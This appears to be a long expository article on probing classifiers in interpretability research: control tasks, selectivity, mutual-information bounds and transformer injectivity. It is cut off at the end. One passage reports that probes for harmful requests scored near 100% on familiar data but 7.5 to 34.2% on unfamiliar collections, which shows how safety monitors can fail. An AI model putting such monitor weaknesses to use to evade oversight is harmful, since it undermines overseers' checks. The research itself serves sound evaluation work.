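# What a probe of a neural network should measure: mutual information, description length and distance structure

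## What is a probe, and what does its score leave open?

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from the internal vectors of a neural network, while the network stays unchanged. The property may be a word's part of speech, the syntax of a sentence, the colour of an object in a picture or the truth of a statement. Probes came into use around 2015 in research on language processing. They are now among the most common tools in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute. They also have practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added them to deployed versions of its Gemini models.

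A probing experiment usually produces an accuracy score: the probe might name the right part of speech for 97 words in 100, for example. Researchers disagree about what that number shows about the network. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that earlier researchers took a high score as a sign of the "quality" of the vectors, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in them, often without defining these words. Several groups have since proposed differing definitions.

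### Layers and representations

A neural network processes its input in stages, the layers. Each layer takes in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and puts out new ones. A language model first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector that ignores the surrounding text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer then makes two additions to each token's vector. Attention brings in material from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as

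$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step; the formula leaves out a rescaling operation. The vector $h_\ell$ that belongs to a token is its representation at layer $\ell$. It has 768 numbers in BERT-base, a 12-layer model of 2018, and 4,096 in the 28-layer GPT-J-6B. A single one of these numbers seldom has a meaning that a person could name, so a probe normally reads the whole vector.

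Attention adds information from the surrounding words to each word's vector, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The vector can therefore encode facts that the word alone does not determine.

### Part of speech and the dependency tree

Two such facts recur throughout the research on probes. "Greed can blind love", an example from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, is short enough to analyse by hand:

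| Position | Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greed | noun | blind | subject |
| 2 | can | auxiliary | blind | auxiliary |
| 3 | blind | verb | (root) | – |
| 4 | love | noun | blind | object |

The last two columns describe a dependency tree. Every word except the root has an edge to one other word, its head, so the four words have three edges. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Greed" and "love" are at distance 2, through "blind", although they are at opposite ends of the sentence. To turn the tree into a word-by-word task, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, have the probe predict the position of each word's head. The answer is 3 for "greed", "can" and "love", and they exclude the root.

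The same words have different roles in "love is blind", where "blind" is an adjective and "love" is the subject. A probe that receives just the vector for "blind" can tell the verb from the adjective only if that vector contains some information about the context.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer of a network carries information about parts of speech. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs annotated sentences through the network and stores each word's vector at that layer. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with grammatical annotations. If the network splits a word into pieces, the researcher must also choose how to get one vector for the word. Pimentel and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces, while Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal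 Sleuthing*, keep only the last.

The researcher then pairs each stored vector with its label, and a training algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out data, examples not used in training, which need to be chosen with care. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) probed models that answer questions about pictures. They kept all questions about one image, along with its blurred and noisy copies, on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising a picture from its training set.

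Belinkov writes the result as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, the performance of a probe $g$ on a network $f$, given the network's training data $\mathcal{D}_O$ and the probe's training data $\mathcal{D}_P$. The score depends on all four, but the conclusion researchers want to draw is mainly about the network.

The probe itself comes in two common kinds. A linear probe computes

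$$\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

A linear probe forms one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible label, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Its boundary between any two labels is flat. A multi-layer probe adds one or more hidden layers before the final sums, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ here replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the boundary bend. For example, a multi-layer probe can detect a property that holds exactly when two numbers have opposite signs, which no linear probe can do from those two numbers.

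A more flexible probe also has more weights. For vectors of 1,024 numbers and 45 tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. People who favour linear probes want to find information that is easy to extract. Others favour larger probes because a network may well encode useful properties non-linearly.

### From image classifiers to current language models

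The earliest studies of this type, which Belinkov dates to 2015, trained classifiers on static word embeddings, tables with one fixed vector per word. The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to many layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

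Alain and Bengio saw that this was odd, because a layer can only transform what it receives, so a deeper layer never holds more information about the picture than an earlier one. To explain the result, they compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person see the lion and run. Their probes measured how easily the category could be read from each layer, not how much information the layer held. Much of the later dispute is about this distinction.

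Three years later, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, gave probing a uniform format for language tasks. Their "edge probes" treat each task as labelling an edge between stretches of a sentence. Given "atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe has to output "nominal subject". The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked stretches, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come through them. The four models tested included ELMo and BERT, both from 2018. Context helped most with syntax. For ELMo, it raised the score on dependency labels from 80.4 to 93.9, compared with gains of 1 to 5 points on finer questions of meaning, such as whether Mary in "Mary pushed John" is aware of the pushing.

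Probes can still recover syntax from newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examined 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. In all of them, the vectors separated finite clauses (those with a tensed verb) from bare clauses more strongly than they separated infinitival clauses from bare ones. Li and Subramani studied 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and predicted the inflection of English words (plural, past tense and the like) with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer.

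Researchers now also probe for properties that treebanks don't annotate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into the activations of OLMo 3 32B. The procedure is the same as in 2016, with a frozen model, a linear classifier and held-out trials.

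### Counting in bits

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right but doesn't account for the probe's confidence in each answer. Several of the rival definitions measure in bits instead, using three quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty before anyone looks at the vector. For a property $T$ with possible values $t$,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

If four tags are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the tag. The entropy is lower when some tags are more likely than others. With 16 tags it can be at most 4 bits, and Pimentel and colleagues estimate 3.61 bits for English text.

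Cross-entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the probe has made its prediction. If $q(t \mid r)$ is the probability that the probe gives to tag $t$ after reading the vector $r$, then over $N$ held-out words

$$H_q(T \mid R) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(t_i \mid r_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the correct tag. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of about 0.71 leaves 0.5 bits. In the example with four tags it has brought the uncertainty down from 2 bits to 0.5, and so has recovered 1.5. Two probes with perfect accuracy can lie far apart on this scale: at a probability of 0.99 for the right tag the remainder is about 0.01 bits, and at 0.51 it is nearly a whole bit.

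The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cost of a wrong forecast, the extra bits that result from using probabilities $q$ where the true ones are $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log_2\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Suppose a vector really leaves two tags equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the probe gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Its cross-entropy is then about 1.21 bits, and the surplus of 0.21 is the KL divergence. The same holds on average over all vectors:

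$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain with a perfect probe, and the second is the actual probe's error. An experiment measures only their sum. The half bit in the four-tag example may come from real ambiguity, the probe's error, or both, so the vectors hold at least 1.5 bits, apart from sampling error. When Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT, a 2018 model, 0.23 of the 3.61 bits remained for English. The accuracies that Li and Subramani report for inflection suggest that little uncertainty about the grammar of single words remains with newer models, too.

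### What 97% leaves open

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags from the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe chose the right tag out of 45 for 97.2% of words, and a probe with a hidden layer did so for 97.3%. The optimistic interpretation is that ELMo, which was trained on text without tags, had already arranged its vectors by part of speech, so the probe had little left to learn.

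But the probe had also been trained on tens of thousands of tagged sentences, so if the vectors let it recognise a word, it could have memorised the word's usual tag. More generally, Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of the input. The problem persists in models newer than ELMo. In the early layers of the models that Li and Subramani tested, probes identified the dictionary form of English words with 80 to 100% accuracy, but did about as well when each word form was given a random label.

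Part of a probe's score can also come from the input alone. Most English words have one dominant part of speech, which a probe can guess without seeing the sentence. When Tenney and colleagues gave their probe only ELMo's context-free word vectors, it scored 90.4 on part of speech, against 96.7 with the full model (these are F1 scores, which combine missed labels and false ones, on a different corpus from Hewitt and Liang's). Simple inputs therefore set a floor of 90.4, which leaves 6.3 points for context to explain. Training does not account for all of that gain. ELMo with random weights above its word vectors also beat the floor, and across the tasks training accounted for a little over 70% of the improvement. Alain and Bengio had found the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits, whose untrained layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

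Probes of current models also need to be compared with a baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) accepts one of its probes only if it beats a classifier based on word statistics by at least 10 percentage points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on two Gemma 3 models. The probes scored between 98.8 and 100% on data like their training data, but between 7.5 and 34.2% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. This drop shows that the higher scores don't measure how well the probes detect harmfulness in general. It doesn't prove that the probes relied on telltale words, since a real signal could also shift from one collection to another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar problem with truth probes, some of which failed on statements as simple as negations.

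A low score is also ambiguous, because the property may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it, as Barez and colleagues note. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, probing measures only whether the information is available, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether the network uses it.

The competing definitions each put a different quantity in the place of accuracy:

- Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which each word type has a random label.
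- Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the property that the representation removes, on average, for a reader without limits; the gain subtracts what a simpler baseline would remove.
- Usable information is the same reduction for a reader who may use only a stated family of predictors, such as linear ones.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the cost of learning or sending the probe.
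- A structural probe replaces the labels with geometry, and asks whether some linear map makes the squared distances between word vectors match the distances in the dependency tree.

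## Has the representation encoded the property, or has the probe learned it?

Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from vectors that preserve all the information in a sentence. The probe could, for example, reconstruct the sentence and compute the answer from it. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from its labelled examples rather than what the network learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies their paper, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to classify images.

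The problem also arises when the vectors keep only part of the sentence, as long as they reveal which word they belong to. The essay's example is an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose vectors do not distinguish R from S. If the vectors also identify the word, a probe can memorise from its training data which words are R and which are S, and so score well even though the network does not distinguish them.

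### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second task, called a control task, in which memorising is the only way to succeed. The control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the set of possible labels, but assigns each word type (an entry in the vocabulary) an independently drawn random label, which is used for every occurrence of that type. The network cannot have learned these random labels in training, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember the word's label.

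For parts of speech, the researcher draws a tag $C(v)$ for every word type $v$, with each of the 45 tags coming up about as often as it does in real text. The control labels for a sentence of $T$ words are then

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big).$$

If the draw makes "blind" an adverb, it is an adverb both in "greed can blind love" and in "love is blind".

Dependency edges need a different design, since a head at a fixed position such as 9 does not exist in a sentence of four words. Hewitt and Liang therefore draw one of three behaviours for each word type: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. One possible draw for the example sentence is this:

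| Position | Word | Real head | Behaviour drawn | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greed | 3 | last word | 4 |
| 2 | can | 3 | itself | 2 |
| 3 | blind | (root) | first word | 1 |
| 4 | love | 3 | first word | 1 |

In a sentence of ten words, "greed" would attach to position 10 instead.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, both measured on held-out sentences. On the control task, a probe that memorised perfectly would be right on every word that appeared in the training data and could only guess at the others.

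### Linear and multi-layer probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each candidate head $h_j$ for a word $h_i$ as $h_j^{\top} A h_i$. Probes with hidden layers had 1,000 units in each.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
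| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points, so the small real gain may come from the probe's greater power to memorise. Even the linear probe gave the right arbitrary label to 71% of words, so linearity alone does not prevent memorising. On dependency edges, the hidden layer raises real accuracy by 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees, and accept that a researcher might prefer the less selective probe in such a case.

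They then looked for ways to make probes more selective without losing much accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well for part of speech, lowering the control score from 92.8 to 80.6 but the real score only from 97.3 to 97.2. A linear probe limited to ten intermediate numbers had a real score of 97.0 and a control score of 64.0, for a selectivity of 33.0. Both small probes have about 10,700 weights. The main difference is that the first replaces negative intermediate numbers with zero, yet their control scores are 16.6 points apart. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

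Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best for making the dependency-edge probe with one hidden layer more selective. It raised selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5. Training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of 39,832 made part-of-speech probes more selective, but it made the dependency probes much less accurate. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech.

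Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the most popular way of restricting probes at the time. A dropout rate of 40% raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. But on part of speech, the probes with one and two hidden layers became slightly less selective, because their control scores rose. A likely reason is that dropout reduces how much a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, and memorised control labels aren't quirks of this kind, since "love" has the same label in the held-out sentences as in the training sentences.

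The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the treebank tags as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them, making the distinction itself rather than reading it from the representation.

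Li and Subramani repeated the comparison on their 25 newer models, giving the nonlinear probes a hidden layer of only 64 units. Linear probes were again more selective on average, for both dictionary forms and inflection, although the results for inflection varied a good deal. Selectivity for inflection was 40 to 60 points, so the probes could read much more grammar from these models than memorising individual words would explain.

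### Untrained networks as a baseline

An older way to check a probe is to keep the labels and change the network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state. Some were trained language models and others had random weights. The probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 fine-grained labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives results for the best layer of each network and for a baseline that always picks a word's most frequent tag.

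| | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Language model (63 million sentences) | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network came within about three points of the trained one on part of speech. It also beat the most-frequent-tag method, which ignores context, so its vectors must have contained some information about context. Random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector, and Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe recovers those words and memorises which combinations go with which tag. This needs many examples, which would explain why the untrained network's performance collapsed when they cut the probe's training data to 1%.

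They tested the explanation by training probes to name a word a few positions away. The probes did worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones, so recovering neighbouring words cannot explain why trained networks did better on syntax.

Hewitt and Liang combined the two checks by putting untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on these layers reached a part-of-speech accuracy of 96.3 with a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 97.2 and 26.0 on ELMo's first layer. The word vectors may well encode part of speech, but the untrained layers had learned nothing. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The ELMo result shows that this encoding need not come from the layer being probed.

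*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the untrained network as a formal null hypothesis. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical tests appeared to show emotional responses in a dead fish. In the paper's experiment, a BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe of the resulting vectors predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper proposes testing each finding against such networks, and reports that this removes some false discoveries from probing and makes many effects much smaller. Other comparison networks can be used for narrower questions. For example, resetting a single block of layers tests what that block contributes.

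### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline, but they reject control tasks. Their first objection is that a control task does not resemble a linguistic task, because giving every word type a single label removes ambiguity from the language, and with it the part of tagging that requires context.

They also point out that a lookup table solves the control task optimally. It returns the label that a word had in the training data, and the most common label if the word is new. If $u$ is the share of new words in the held-out data and $m$ is the share of those words that happen to have the most common label, its accuracy is

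$$1 - u(1 - m).$$

If 3% of the words are new and $m$ is 13%, for instance, the table would score 97.4%. The same method reaches about 90% on real parts of speech, judging by Zhang and Bowman's baseline, so its selectivity would be negative. Yet the table has no trained weights, and by that measure it is simpler than any probe. Selectivity therefore does not measure simplicity in general.

Pimentel and colleagues' third objection is that probes shouldn't be penalised for memorising. People who know a language have memorised thousands of words, so a criterion that favours probes with little capacity to memorise leaves out part of linguistic knowledge. They also don't accept the mistagged proper nouns as evidence for simple probes. The probe with a hidden layer was more accurate overall, so they expect a simpler one to mislead researchers more often. They argue that, in terms of information,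 learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

These objections count against using selectivity to choose the best probe, since the most selective probe may miss information the representation contains. They count much less against using selectivity to measure memorisation, because a task that a lookup table solves perfectly is a good test of whether a probe can act as one.

### Random labels, readable words

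Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that the control task's score does not depend on the probe alone. Even using the task as a test of memory assumes that it does. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method places trained vectors, called a "prefix", before the sentence, and the language model then predicts the label as its next token. They applied all three methods to GPT-2 (2019) and to a copy with random weights.

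| Method | Trained: part of speech | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Untrained: part of speech | Untrained: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the untrained baseline. On random weights it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn little by itself. Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the control scores, which fall for every method once the weights are random. The control labels are arbitrary, but they depend on the identity of the word, which GPT-2's training had made easier to read. In Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, training had made the identity of neighbouring words harder to read. A difference in selectivity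 between two networks can therefore come from how easily a probe can read word identity from each.

The same effect complicates Li and Subramani's finding that probes predict dictionary forms hardly better than they predict random labels. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy. But an English word form nearly always determines its dictionary form, so a probe can do both the real task and the control task by recognising the word form. The two accuracies should therefore be nearly equal even if the vectors encode the word perfectly.

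Negative selectivity has a similar explanation. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 training snapshots of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every snapshot for two of the properties, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the dependency tree. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily recover word identity, whereas distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the models were becoming more informative about both properties. For part of speech, the control score hardly changed, so the selectivity curve was nearly the accuracy curve shifted down.

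Selectivity is most informative when two probes are given the same vectors and score about the same on the real task, as in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of probes scoring 97.2 and 97.3. The network then contributes equally to both control scores, so the difference in selectivity shows how much more one probe can rely on recognising words. A single probe's selectivity depends on the labels, the network and the probe, and a value of zero does not mean that the property is absent.

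### Control tasks for current models

Most properties that researchers now probe for do not belong to single words, so assigning a random label to each word type makes little sense. The simplest substitute is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for 13 models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Probes sorted the state of the evidence into three classes with 69 to 91% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance, when the labels were shuffled. This rules out some faults in the procedure, but it is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. Even a probe large enough to memorise every shuffled example would score 33% on new ones, the same as a small probe, because what it memorised does not apply to them.

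*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question about a picture a fixed random answer letter, which has the same weakness if no question recurs in the held-out data. It reports selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, and below 10 at a position meant to hold intermediate visual reasoning. These figures help compare the two positions, but they provide little evidence of how much the probe can memorize.

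The data split can change what selectivity means too. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the probability of a word given the previous word, and for the control they gave each pair of words a random value. No pair occurred in both the training and the test data, so memorising the values could not help. The control probe's score was negative because it did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting that score from the real probe's score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

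A closer equivalent of the original design starts from whatever regularity a probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied vectors from models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied each vector into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled it by whether the answer came out right. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well merely by working out the position. They built two controls against this:

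- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, and a probe can learn nothing beyond that rate.

Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above an unsuccessful one, and chance is 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, against 0.62 for the origin control and 0.55 for the within-position control. On Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. The probes therefore detect something beyond position in most tasks, though on causal judgement Qwen's probe scored 0.52, slightly below its origin control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanges whole sequences of labels between inputs to protect against the same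 shortcut in small models trained on formal puzzles. The control probes stayed at the accuracy that position alone allows, about 50% for judging whether a count is odd or even, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

None of these controls tests whether the text alone would be enough to predict the property. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses short strings of characters from the scenario instead of the model's vectors. It also includes a control with shuffled labels and a probe that uses a random compression of each vector to 64 numbers. The compressed vectors keep some of the original information, so the paper treats that probe's score as a comparison with a restricted representation, not as chance level.

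## What follows if a probe should estimate mutual information?

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but it doesn't define how much information the vectors hold. Pimentel and colleagues propose a definition that leaves the probe out. They ask how far knowing a word's vector $R$ reduces the uncertainty about a property $T$, for a reader who knows all the relevant probabilities. This reduction is the mutual information,

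$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the property before the reader sees the vector, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose four tags are equally likely, and the vector determines the tag for three quarters of the words and leaves two equally likely tags for the rest. Then $H(T)$ is 2 bits, $H(T\mid R)$ is 0.25 bits, and the mutual information is the difference, 1.75 bits.

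### A probe's loss gives a lower bound

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(t\mid r)$ of the tags given a vector, so nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly. A trained probe supplies approximate probabilities $q(t\mid r)$ instead. Its cross-entropy exceeds the true remaining uncertainty by the KL divergence, as multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm shows:

$$\begin{aligned}
H(T\mid R) &= -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(t\mid r)\big]\\
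&= -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(t\mid r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}\right]\\
&= H_q(T\mid R) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The KL divergence, which is the probe's own error, is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

Suppose the entropy of the tags is 3.61 bits, and two probes of the same vectors leave 0.6 and 0.4 bits of uncertainty about them. The first result means the vectors hold at least 3.01 bits of information about the tags, and the second means they hold at least 3.21. Both bounds are true, but the second is closer to the real value. The 0.2-bit difference comes from the probes, since the vectors are the same. The bounds require held-out data, because a probe can memorise its training examples, which can push its loss on them below the true uncertainty.

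Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher should always use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes of varying depth, width and dropout, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

They also call it a "false dichotomy" to ask, as Hewitt and Liang do, whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. A probe learns the relation between vectors and tags, $p(t\mid r)$, from labelled examples. Learning it better reduces the probe's error but adds no information to the vectors. Measured by mutual information, even the vectors in Hewitt and Liang's invented language contain the distinction between R and S, because they identify each word, and a reader who knows the language could recover its class. Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network itself has made the distinction,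 which mutual information does not measure.

*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between a model's representations and a linguistic property.

### A sentence and its vectors hold the same information

Mutual information obeys a rule called the data-processing inequality: no computation on $R$ can increase the information about $T$. To see why, take any function $c$. Whoever has $R$ can compute $c(R)$, so the information in $R$ splits into two parts,

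$$I(T;R) = I(T;c(R)) + I(T;R\mid c(R)),$$

namely what $c(R)$ reveals and what $R$ reveals to someone who already has $c(R)$. Neither part can be negative, so $I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R))$.

Pimentel and colleagues apply the rule to a network $f$ that turns a sentence $S$ into a sequence of vectors $f(S)$. They assume that different inputs always get different vectors. The proof then has three steps:

1. The network computes the vectors from the sentence alone, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S))$.
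2. No two sentences share their vectors, so some function $f^{-1}$ turns the vectors back into the sentence. Applying it is another computation, so $I(T;f(S)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S)))$.
3. The recovered sentence is the original one, so $I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S)$.

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

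The proof doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights that gives different inputs different vectors holds as much information about syntax as the best language model, and so does every layer of either network. A table that assigned each sentence an arbitrary serial number would hold as much too. The result also applies to properties other than syntax. A reader without limits could tell whether a statement is true from the sentence alone, and so could also tell from an untrained network's vectors. Alain and Bengio's photograph printed as hexadecimal code is another example.

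Pimentel and colleagues draw this consequence themselves. They write that with perfect probes, probing gives insight into language and none into the representations.

### Do different inputs get different vectors?

The argument assumes that no two inputs share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that there are infinitely many more possible vectors of real numbers than possible sentences, so the probability of two sentences getting exactly the same vector is zero. But a network doesn't assign vectors at random, and some of its operations, such as normalisation, can map different inputs to the same output.

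In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers are injective with probability one, meaning that different inputs give different outputs. Most current language models are of this type, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. With the usual smooth components, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, using an attention head that copies the first token that differs. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. The number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite,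 so the same holds for all pairs at once. They then show that, with probability one, a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps does not move the weights to a setting where two prompts share a final vector.

Someone could still build a network that violates the result, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same starting vector. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared every pair of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They also recovered prompts from GPT-2's vectors, using an algorithm that works from left to right, runs candidate tokens through the network at each position, and keeps the one whose vector matches. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds each on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The final vector alone identifies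 the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

The result for decoder-only models is in one respect weaker than what Pimentel and colleagues assumed for BERT, whose attention works in both directions. Each vector in a decoder-only model identifies only the text up to and including its own token, so only the last vector identifies the whole sentence. For example, "greed" gets the same vector in "greed can blind love" and "greed blinds love", because no words come before it in either. But its syntactic head is at position 3 in the first sentence and position 2 in the second, so a probe can't determine the head's position from that vector alone.

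The proofs treat weights and vectors as real numbers with unlimited precision, a simplification that Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In a computer, a vector has only finitely many possible values. The final vector of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify each token. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all prompts that long are random strings that nobody would write.

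Three studies examined what rounding does to actual models:

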